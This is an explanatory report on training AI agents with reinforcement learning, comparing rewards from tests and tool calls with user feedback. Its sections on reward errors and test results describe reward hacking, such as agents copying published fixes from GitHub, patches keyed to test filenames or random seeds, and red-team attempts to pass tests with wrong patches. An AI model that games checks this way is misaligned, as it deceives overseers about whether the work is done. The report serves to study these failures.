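# Training AI agents on tool outcomes and on user feedback: how the two reward signals compare

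## How an agent is trained from a reward

An AI agent is a large language model running in a loop with tools. The model is a program that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. The agent can open files, run commands or search the web, and it reads the results before it acts again. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward can come from the tools, as when a set of tests passes, or from users, who rate the agent's answers, keep or delete its edits, and complain. Developers want an agent that does the job well, and both kinds of reward measure that only indirectly.

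### From a task to a score

When a coding agent has to fix a bug, for example, the model reads the bug report and writes text that ends in a tool call, such as a command to list the project's files. The software around the model pauses it, runs the command and appends the output to the text the model is working from. The model then opens a file, edits it, runs the program, reads the error and edits again, until it marks the job as finished or reaches a limit on steps. The complete record of one attempt, including tool calls and their results, is called a rollout. At the end, a verifier (a program or another model that decides whether a rollout counts as correct) runs the tests and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

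Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it acts as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. Wolfe, in *Agentic RL*, describes training as alternating between two operations. The first samples a batch of rollouts from the current policy and scores them. The second uses the scores to change the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. The cycle then repeats with new rollouts from the updated model. Rollouts from the current version of the model are called on-policy data.

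Chatbot training mostly used a shorter loop than agent training does. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) models it as a decision problem with a single step, in which one prompt leads to one response and one score. An agent takes many steps, observes only part of its environment's state at each step, and can change the environment as it goes. Each rollout therefore needs its own clean copy of the environment, or a file deleted in one attempt would be missing in the next.

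This training requires many scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 answers apiece, for a total of about 5.3 million scored answers. Much of the difference between the two kinds of reward arises because a checking program can easily score that many answers, while people reading long answers one by one cannot.

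### How a number changes the weights

The rule that turns scores into weight changes is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward the policy earns, so the left side is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that average fastest. On the right, $\tau$ is a rollout, $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the model takes, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave that action. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction of weight change that makes the action more probable. The advantage $A_t$ is how much better the action turned out than average. The update makes the action more probable if $A_t$ is positive and less probable if it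 is negative. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many rollouts.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the formula from the average reward over all possible rollouts. It then presents REINFORCE, an algorithm Williams published in 1992, as one way to implement the formula. Two points in the derivation matter for comparing rewards.

Training can subtract an average reward, called a baseline, from each rollout's reward. Without a baseline, if rewards are 0 and 1, only successful rollouts change the weights. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected direction of the update, but it makes the update much less noisy, so training needs fewer rollouts.

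The probability of a rollout is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the policy's weights. Developers therefore need only a score, not a mathematical model of the compiler, the website or the user. A test result and a thumbs-up both enter the formula only through $A_t$.

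### Eight attempts at one task

The formula leaves open how to work out the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheap way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second large network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts of the same task and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

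$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose the agent tries one bug fix eight times and two attempts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the eight had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success affects training more than a common one.

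In the basic version, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. The file search that found the bug and the unnecessary steps after it both get +1.73, and only over many rollouts does training reinforce the search more than the unnecessary steps.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The same happens if all eight pass, because every reward then equals the mean of 1. (The standard deviation is also 0 in both cases, so implementations commonly add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The rewards from such a group don't change the model. The group can affect the model only through a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy, which many versions of GRPO include.

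Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved the general rule for pass-or-fail rewards. With $k$ passes among $G$ attempts, and leaving that penalty aside, the update is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions that would make the passing and the failing attempts more probable. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation. With eight attempts it is 0 for no passes, 0.433 for two, 0.5 for four and 0 again for eight.

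Unanimous groups are common. If the agent solves a task with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For eight attempts, that is under 1% when the agent succeeds half the time and 66% when it succeeds one time in twenty. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44%. The agent therefore learns little from even a flawless test suite when tasks are far above or below its current level. *DAPO* (2025) samples extra tasks and discards the unanimous groups before each update.

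Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences between rewards. *StateAlign* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, multiplies the reward for success by 0.8 for each additional step the agent takes to reach it. If a group of eight successes under a reward like that had two earning 1.0 and six earning 0.8, the mean would be 0.85 and the standard deviation 0.087. The advantages under GRPO would be +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if the six slower attempts had failed. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which would give +0.15 and −0.05, but Lambert notes that hard tasks with one lucky success then count for less.

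GRPO also requires several attempts at the same task. Tests can grade eight bug fixes as easily as one, but a user who asked for a fix normally sees and reacts to only one. Training on user reactions therefore needs another standard of comparison, such as a prediction network, as in PPO, or a model that predicts how the user would have reacted to the other seven fixes. Group comparison can be awkward with tool outcomes too. Wolfe reports that the developers of GLM-5.2 went back to PPO because very long rollouts split into unequal numbers of pieces.

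### Sorting the signals

The signals that developers turn into rewards differ in two ways. A signal can come from the environment or from a person. Someone may have produced it to judge the work, or developers may infer a judgement from something that happened anyway.

| | Produced to judge the work | Produced for another reason, read as a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| From the environment | Test passage | Tool success, step count |
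| From a person | Ratings: thumbs-up, stars, a choice between two answers | Accepted edits, follow-up messages |

A test belongs on the left because somebody wrote it to separate correct results from incorrect ones. A command that runs without an error shows only that it ran, and it may have been the wrong command. A programmer who keeps a suggested line of code does so to get on with the work, and one who writes "no, the other file" wants the other file fixed. Some cases fit both sides, such as "That worked, thanks", which is partly a verdict and partly politeness.

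The usual label for the right-hand column is "implicit", but papers apply the word to such different signals that it hardly distinguishes anything. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) uses it for information about progress contained in the environment's responses. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses it for what users write in their next message. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who copies an answer, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses mouse movements and gaze direction. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) reserves the word for judgements inferred from actions and excludes what the user states outright, so a written complaint is implicit for Liu and colleagues but not for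 the survey. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to both user actions and tool results in the phrase "implicit, such as a re-query or a passing test".

The rest of this report uses three plainer terms. A tool-outcome reward is any reward computed from what happened in the agent's environment, which covers the whole top row of the table. Explicit user feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose. A behavioural user signal is an action, such as keeping an edit or sending a complaint, that the user takes for another reason but developers treat as a judgement.

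### Human ratings first, automatic checks later

In games the environment supplies a score, and reinforcement learning had its early successes there. Many goals have no score. Experiments with human ratings go back to at least 2009, but they ran into the arithmetic of scale. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged direct human reward prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing agent, and asked which was better. They then trained a separate network to predict the answers. That network is a reward model: a model trained to predict a human judgement and used to score rollouts that nobody has judged. If it gives two clips total scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, its predicted probability that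 a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an option that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred. The experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

Developers applied this method to language models, and it became standard as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Automatic checks replaced it in mathematics and code within about a year. In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* still scored answers with a reward model, but that model's training data came from checking answers by rule. That November, *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a function that verifies the answer, and it coined the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* used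 answer checks for mathematics and test cases for code. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training. DeepSeek-AI avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because models had learned to exploit them during large-scale training. It kept them for general helpfulness, which has no automatic check, but used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates. The 66,000 comparisons used to train the helpfulness model came from another language model, not from users.

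### Errors in the reward

Automatic checks are sometimes wrong too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes the reward the designer intends, $r^*$, from the reward the verifier gives, $\tilde{r}$. A false positive is a bad result rewarded as good, and its rate, $P(\tilde{r}=1 \mid r^*=0)$, is the share of bad results that are rewarded. A false negative is a good result that is not rewarded, and its rate is $P(\tilde{r}=0 \mid r^*=1)$.

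A single test error can change which of the eight bug fixes the update reinforces. If the tests wrongly pass one of the six bad fixes, the group has three passes, each with an advantage of +1.29, and five failures, each with −0.77. The update then reinforces the bad fix as strongly as the two good ones, whose advantage has fallen from +1.73. If the tests instead reject one of the two good fixes, that fix gets an advantage of −0.38 and the update makes it less likely.

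User feedback can also contain false positives and false negatives. A thumbs-up for a confident wrong answer is a false positive. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* points out that a satisfied user may never press "copy". Developers who treat the missing click as disapproval create a false negative.

Errors also differ in whether they follow a pattern. The chance of a random error may depend on whether the attempt was actually good, but on nothing else about it. For example, a checker might misjudge one result in twenty at random. A systematic error is tied to some feature of the task or the attempt, so it recurs, as when a checker rejects "0.5" whenever the answer key has "1/2". An agent can learn to produce or avoid the features that lead to systematic errors, but it cannot learn to exploit random ones.

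Reward hacking is raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The agent need not intend this, since the training update strengthens whatever behaviour earned the score. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, one caused by the agent's own behaviour rather than by a gap in the tests, such as a case nobody thought to cover. In one of the team's examples, an agent retrieves the project's published fix from the internet and passes the tests without debugging anything.

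## Test results as the reward

Most of the tests used to reward coding agents come from the history of open-source software. On the code-sharing site GitHub, users describe bugs or missing features in posts called issues, and programmers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes that often include new tests. Once a project accepts such a change, its history contains a problem, a solution and tests that can check other solutions. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned these records into tasks for measuring language models, and developers now train agents on collections that copy its design.

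### From an issue to a pass or a fail

One of these tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is that pylint's diagram generator ignores type hints, the notes in a program that state what kind of value a variable holds. The repository snapshot is the whole project as it stood before the fix. The reference fix, or "gold patch", is the change the project's programmers accepted, and the tests come from the same pull request. The agent receives only the issue and the snapshot, and it submits a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove.

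Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 Python projects. They kept accepted changes that resolved an issue and touched the tests, then ran the tests with and without the rest of the change. At least one test had to fail without the fix and pass with it, which left 2,294 tasks. These fail-to-pass tests check the requested behaviour. Pass-to-pass tests succeed both before and after the fix, and they check that a patch hasn't broken anything else. The reward for a patch $p$ is

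$$R(p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes with } p \text{ applied}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The reward gives no partial credit, so a patch that passes 120 of 121 tests earns 0, the same as an empty patch. SWE-bench tasks have about 121 tests on average, but 60% of them have exactly one fail-to-pass test, so whether the agent is judged to have resolved the issue often depends on a single test.

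The same method produces training tasks. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, released 2,438 tasks, each with an environment for running the code. *R2E-Gym* (2025) is another collection of such tasks. The Qwen Team, in *The Verification Horizon*, automated the construction. Software splits an accepted change into the fix and its tests, then an agent builds the environment and repairs it until the tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

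Training adds time limits. *VerlTool* (2025) allows 90 seconds for each interaction with the environment, 300 seconds for computing the reward and 20 minutes for the whole attempt. An attempt that runs over gets a reward of 0, and the training software leaves it out of the weight update.

The grader also needs protection from the agent. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised benchmark of harder tasks, the verifier undoes any changes the agent made to the tests, then runs them. Its developers also removed the project's version history, and they cut off network access after a leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

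The tests themselves may be wrong. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual check on a new task involves only two versions of the code, the original and the reference fix. This check proves that an agent can earn the reward, but other correct fixes may still fail the tests, and wrong ones may pass.

### What a pass leaves out

Developers like this reward because nobody has to read the patch. Rerunning a test normally gives the same result, although a different operating system or Python version can make some tests fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. *SWE-RM* (2025) lists Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 among the models trained with this kind of feedback.

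Test results are easier to obtain than a person's judgment, but *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes test execution as an important bottleneck in training agents, since every attempt needs a working copy of the project and a run of its tests. The signal is also sparse, because an attempt may involve dozens of commands and yield one digit.

The reward depends only on the test outcomes. A patch that pastes the same fifty lines into three files scores as well as a tidy one, so the reward doesn't reflect maintainability. It also doesn't reflect behaviour that no test exercises. Zhang and colleagues describe a patch to pandas, a data-analysis library, that passed every original test while ignoring one of the function's options. Because the tests run only on the final state of the repository, an agent that copied the published fix receives the same reward of 1 as an agent that found the bug.

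Intent is even harder to capture, because the people involved may never have written it down and the issue text doesn't record their conversations or habits. The Qwen Team found training tasks whose instructions were a few words long or pointed to private Slack discussions, and tests that required a typo in the output.

### Wrong patches that pass

The simplest measurement uses MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 tests per exercise. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) drew 16 solutions per exercise from a small coding model and ran both sets of tests on them. Of the solutions that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extended ones.

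Some of these programs were not bad, because the extended tests contain errors too. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases from later training in which a program earned the reward and then failed the extended tests, and found that 47.57% of the programs were verifiably wrong. In other cases the extended tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the exercise ruled out, or ran into time limits. Zhang's first set of rules had put the share of wrong programs at 69%, but it fell as closer inspection cleared more of them. For two other models, the share was 45% and 63%. Counting every failure of a stricter test as a real error therefore overstates the problem by about a factor of two.

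For agents that work on whole repositories, the most quoted figures come from Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026). Rajan used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had reviewed. The model received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and tried to write patches that passed without solving the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite the audit's early results, in which a wrong patch was accepted on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and at least 25% of R2E-Gym tasks.

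Rajan lowered those numbers in the November 2026 version, after comparing the text of each passing patch with the reference fix and then running the patches that differed on a range of inputs. On three of the 14 tasks previously counted as vulnerable, the supposedly wrong patch was the reference fix itself, which left 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%. For R2E-Gym, the count is now two to four of 16 tasks, or 12.5% to 25%, where the earlier minimum was 25%.

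The rate also depends on the attacking model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, got past the same tests on 57.8% of tasks. Both figures count any difference from the reference fix, including harmless ones. The rates are 8.2% and 21.8% if only differences on inputs mentioned in the issue count. Some accepted patches are still blatant exploits, such as one that changed the program's behaviour only for the exact file names in the test. Even after engineers spent 404 hours fixing or retiring tasks for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Rajan's attacker found a way past the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

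An attack shows what the tests would let through, but an agent in training normally sees neither the tests nor the reference fix. The share of agents' submitted patches that are wrong and still pass matters more for a training reward. Rajan examined 873 passing patches from the data behind an open coding agent, all worded differently from the reference fix. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case that the issue describes. A model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes, including one that detected the tests' random seeds and looked up the answers in a table. Similar checks gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym's training data and 2.3% for a newer collection from Nvidia.

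Zhang and colleagues found a much higher error rate for SWE-Gym, where 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches from a nine-billion-parameter model were wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if two models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke behavior shared by the original code and the reference fix. Different criteria probably explain much of the gap between 2% and 26%, since Rajan looked for errors in what the issue describes, while Zhang and colleagues looked for damage elsewhere. When two of the paper's authors blindly checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, one judged 10 to be wrong and the other 12, which suggests that the true share is nearer a fifth.

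### Correct patches that fail

The pylint task shows the opposite error. The reference fix adds a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the issue never mentions. An agent that makes the diagrams show type hints without adding a function by that name fails at the import, before the tests check any diagrams.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and at least 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one specific implementation, and in another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour missing from the task description. One task was based on a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues. The task described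 only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. Three experts had reviewed each task before it entered the benchmark. OpenAI switched to recommending SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Many had overly strict tests or missing requirements, and some had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The paper argues convincingly that this happens because programmers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one specific change, not to judge every possible solution.

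Training sets have been examined less closely than benchmarks, and a detailed audit of one found it worse. Zhang and colleagues had two models examine every condition in the fail-to-pass tests of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks. Where a condition looked unfair, a coding agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed on that detail, and ran the tests on it. In 55% of the tasks, a fix that at least one of the models considered reasonable failed the tests. In their training sample, 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved had this flaw, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Developers who assume that unsolved tasks are hard may therefore often be mistaking flawed tests for difficulty.

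When the researchers added the missing requirement to the issue text, the model succeeded in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven.

A test with unstated requirements partly measures how well the model remembers the original project. In one pandas task, the agent had to add a warning, and the hidden test required the exact wording from the original project, which the issue didn't give. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning, but only two passed, and both had reproduced that wording. OpenAI saw GPT-5.2 recall a parameter from a project's release notes that the task didn't mention, while solving a task that should have been nearly impossible.

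Answer checkers for mathematics also reject correct work simply because they can't recognise every way of writing it. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. The usual causes were words in the answer, formatting, and notation such as an interval in place of an inequality. During training, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of attempts. Early on, it marked every attempt wrong on half the problems, when only 35% of problems had no correct attempt. The model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts are marked wrong, so the checker was discarding usable problems.

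Language models can quickly write more tests to make up for weak ones, but the reference fix failed 61.9% of the 105 model-written tests that Rajan could evaluate. These tests had ordinary faults, such as a wrong import path or a condition that reversed the documented behaviour. Developers can filter them out by running each test on the reference fix first, but this doesn't show whether the remaining tests catch wrong patches. A model judge approved many of the remaining tests, and of the 42 approvals that Rajan could check, 16 were for tests that the wrong patch still passed.

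### What decides the direction of the error

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. The broad type of verifier is a poor guide. Three verifiers for mathematics from their survey show how far the balance can vary:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 0% | 10.4% |
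| Language model acting as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% |

(The first two rows use the same benchmark, MATH-500. The third uses artificially corrupted wrong answers, so it isn't strictly comparable.)

A checker that compares an answer with a key recognises only the forms its author thought of, so its typical mistake is to reject a correct answer written another way. Tests cover only a few of a program's behaviours, so a faulty program can pass if it gets those right. An answer checker can also accept too much if it checks only a by-product of the task. On one logic benchmark, models had to find a rule that sorts examples into classes, but the checker looked only at the resulting labels. After training, one model listed the labels without giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

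Gupta and Joshi say software tests err mostly by accepting bad code, which is correct for MBPP. It isn't correct for tests from pull requests, where the SWE-Gym audit found high rates of both accepting bad patches and rejecting good ones. The same test file can make both errors. A test that requires a particular function name will reject good patches that use a different name, and if it never runs the neighbouring code, it will also accept patches that break that code. Both errors are likely when the person who wrote the test had one solution in mind.

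Making a checker stricter can reduce the number of wrong answers it accepts but increase the number of correct answers it rejects. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) ran 100 deliberately awkward answers through two open-source mathematics checkers. The looser one accepted 10 of the 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong, and the stricter one accepted none. But the stricter one could read only 76 of the 100 answers, while the looser one could read 90. The stricter checker happened to accept all 40 correct answers in this small sample, but in a more varied set, some of the answers it couldn't read would presumably have been correct.

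### Error rates that move with the agent

Nearly all these figures describe one batch of outputs from particular models. Some would change with a better agent even if the checker's error rates stayed the same. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of bad attempts and rejects 10% of good ones. If the agent succeeds on 20 attempts in 100, the checker rewards 18 good attempts and 8 bad ones, so 31% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If the agent succeeds on 80, the checker rewards 72 good attempts and 2 bad ones, and the share falls to 3%. Among the rejected attempts, the share that were actually good rises from 3% to 31%. The 15.3% for MBPP and the 38.5% for mathematics answers are shares of this kind, so they depend on the agent as well as the checker.

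The checker's error rates can also change with the strength of the model it checks and the difficulty of the problem. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without an answer key. The judges caught weak models' mistakes more easily than strong models' mistakes. In figures Gupta and Joshi take from this work, the share of wrong answers that a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. The judge also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

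Tests may deteriorate in the same way, but this is less certain. Gupta and Joshi call it a hypothesis for any checker with a reference to compare against. Rajan's two attackers support it, since the stronger one defeated the same tests on more than twice as many tasks. Measurements during training have not shown this deterioration so far. In Zhang's MBPP runs, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests did not grow over 400 updates. In Zhang and colleagues' SWE-Gym runs, stronger tests rejected about 19% of the passing patches throughout. Both studies used fairly small models and short runs, and unlike Rajan's attackers, neither model was instructed to look for weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training.

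## Tool-call success, step counts and length as rewards

A single test-suite result doesn't show which of an agent's tool calls helped. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it as a difficulty in training coding agents, because success or failure usually becomes known only after a long sequence of actions. Developers try to make credit assignment easier by also basing rewards on what they can measure along the way, such as whether a call was valid, whether it was the right call, and how many steps the agent used.

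### Good calls in failed attempts, bad calls in successful ones

*Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of an outcome reward penalizing a good tool call. An agent had to name the paternal grandfather of Charles Bretagne Marie de La Trémoille. It sensibly searched for Charles's father first, but then gave the father's name as its answer. The answer was wrong, so the rollout earned 0. Because all the rollout's tokens shared the same advantage, training made the sensible search less likely along with the mistake.

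Averaging over many rollouts eventually separates the two, but slowly. Suppose an agent makes a useful search in half its attempts, and succeeds 40% of the time with the search and 20% without it. The overall success rate is 30%, so the search has an advantage of 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1. But each rollout containing the search gets either +0.7 or −0.3. Because these values vary so much, it takes about 96 such rollouts before their average lies two standard errors above zero. The same success-or-failure reward must also be used to evaluate every other choice the agent made.

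The reverse problem is that training can reinforce bad calls when the rollout later succeeds. The software around an agent often responds to a malformed call with a hint and lets the agent continue, so the rollout can still pass the tests. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this by training a four-billion-parameter model repeatedly on the same 160 bug-fixing tasks, which it could already sometimes solve. With a public training recipe that did not penalise malformed calls, success rose to about 70% and then collapsed by the 11th pass over the tasks.

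They then ended each rollout at the first malformed call, with a reward of 0. They also gave 0 for duplicate calls, exhausted budgets and work the agent never submitted. Success rose steadily to 74.5% but began to collapse at the 42nd pass. Malformed calls could still escape the penalty, because parsers, the programs that turn a model's text into tool calls, silently repair many mistakes. Liu and colleagues fed deliberately malformed turns to four public training frameworks, and each framework still executed most of them. When a call gave the same parameter twice, first with a command that lists files and then with one that deletes a folder, the parsers kept the second value and the deletion command ran.

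The collapse ended when checks ran on the raw text before parsing, and success held at around 80%. Fixes to the training system unrelated to the reward raised it to about 96%. Other teams have trained agents successfully while leaving the hints in, so ending the rollout isn't the only workable policy.

### Scoring a call against a reference

A valid call can still be the wrong call. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, gave partial credit for getting parts of a call right. Their training data included the correct calls for each step, so a program could compare the agent's calls with them. The reward is the sum of a format score, which is 1 if the required parts of the output appear in the right order and 0 otherwise, and a correctness score:

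$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6\cdot\frac{r_{\text{name}}+r_{\text{param}}+r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}}-3$$

The three terms are

$$r_{\text{name}}=\frac{|N\cap \hat N|}{|N\cup \hat N|},\qquad r_{\text{param}}=\sum_j\frac{|K_j\cap \hat K_j|}{|K_j\cup \hat K_j|},\qquad r_{\text{value}}=\sum_j\sum_{k\in K_j}\mathbb{1}[v_{jk}=\hat v_{jk}]$$

$N$ is the set of tool names in the reference calls, $K_j$ is the set of parameter names in reference call $j$, and $v_{jk}$ is the value of parameter $k$ in that call. Hats mark the agent's versions, and the software pairs the agent's calls with the reference calls to give the highest total. $S_{\max}$ is the best possible total, which is 1 plus the number of reference calls plus the number of their parameters. Correctness therefore ranges from −3 to 3, and the whole reward from −3 to 4.

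Suppose the reference call is to a weather tool with the values Paris and Celsius, and the agent calls the same tool with Paris and Fahrenheit. The agent's call scores 1 for the tool, 1 for the parameter names and 1 of 2 for the values, or 3 out of 4. The correctness score is 6 × 3/4 − 3 = 1.5, and valid formatting adds 1, for a total reward of 2.5. A reward based only on exact matches would give this call the same score as a call to the wrong tool.

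With 4,000 training examples, this reward raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 42.0% to 58.4% on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. Training the same model to imitate the reference answers lowered its score to 36.5%. A Llama model, however, gained as much from imitation as from the reward. Qian and colleagues also tested replacing partial credit with an all-or-nothing match on three models. Scores fell by 9.5 points for the smallest Qwen model and 8.2 for the Llama model, but only 1.6 for a mid-sized Qwen model. Giving format as much weight as correctness also lowered all three scores.

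Improvements in tool calling only partly carried over to answering questions. On a set of questions that the agent could research with a search tool, the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 72.0%, compared with a gain of 16 points on the tool-use benchmark. The smallest model improved far more, from 20.8% to 44.0%, presumably because it had been failing to call the tool correctly. An agent also loses reward if it reaches the same information without using the reference calls, much as a correct patch fails a test written for one specific fix.

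### Judging the process without an answer

Many requests come with neither a reference call nor a known answer. Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, proposed a method called RLTR for such cases. It trains only a planner, the part of the agent that chooses tool calls, and leaves another model to write the answer. A checking model reads the planner's rollout and decides whether the calls would gather everything the request needs. With $\gamma_i$ as 1 for "complete" and 0 for "incomplete" in the $i$-th of $N$ checks, the reward is

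$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the format is invalid}\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma_i+R_{\text{repeat}}+R_{\text{error}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The last two terms penalize redundant calls and incorrect tool use. Compared with training the whole agent on a judgement of its final answer, RLTR raised the completeness of tool use by about 8 to 12 points and the quality of final responses by 5 to 6.

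The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures completeness, which the training rewarded. A set of Chinese factual questions with known answers is a better test, and on it an eight-billion-parameter model improved from 45.2% to 51.6%. Part of that gain probably came from splitting the agent in two, because the planner-only design was already three points ahead when both versions learned by imitation.

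Li and colleagues also had people label 925 rollouts as correct or incorrect. A language model's completeness verdicts matched the labels 74.6% of the time, and its verdicts on final answers matched 65.3%. Judging whether an agent has gathered enough information is apparently easier than judging whether its answer is right, but the completeness verdicts still disagreed with the labels on about a quarter of the rollouts.

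### A learned score for each call

The tool-call reward model built by Ma and colleagues scores each call separately. DeepSeek-R1 first labelled the calls in 10,000 rollouts, giving each call one mark for necessity (whether it made real progress) and one for quality (whether its parameters were sensible). Both marks are 0 or 1, and the label is their product, so a well-written but pointless search gets 0. A smaller model then learned to predict the label. For a rollout with $n$ calls and final answer $y$, the reward at turn $i$ is

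$$r_i=\begin{cases}\alpha\,\tilde s_i & \text{for each call, } i\le n\\ \mathbb{1}[y=y^*] & \text{for the final answer}\end{cases}$$

where $\tilde s_i$ is the predicted score, $y^*$ is the correct answer and $\alpha$ is a small weight. In the example about La Trémoille, the search for the father would now earn something even though the answer earned nothing.

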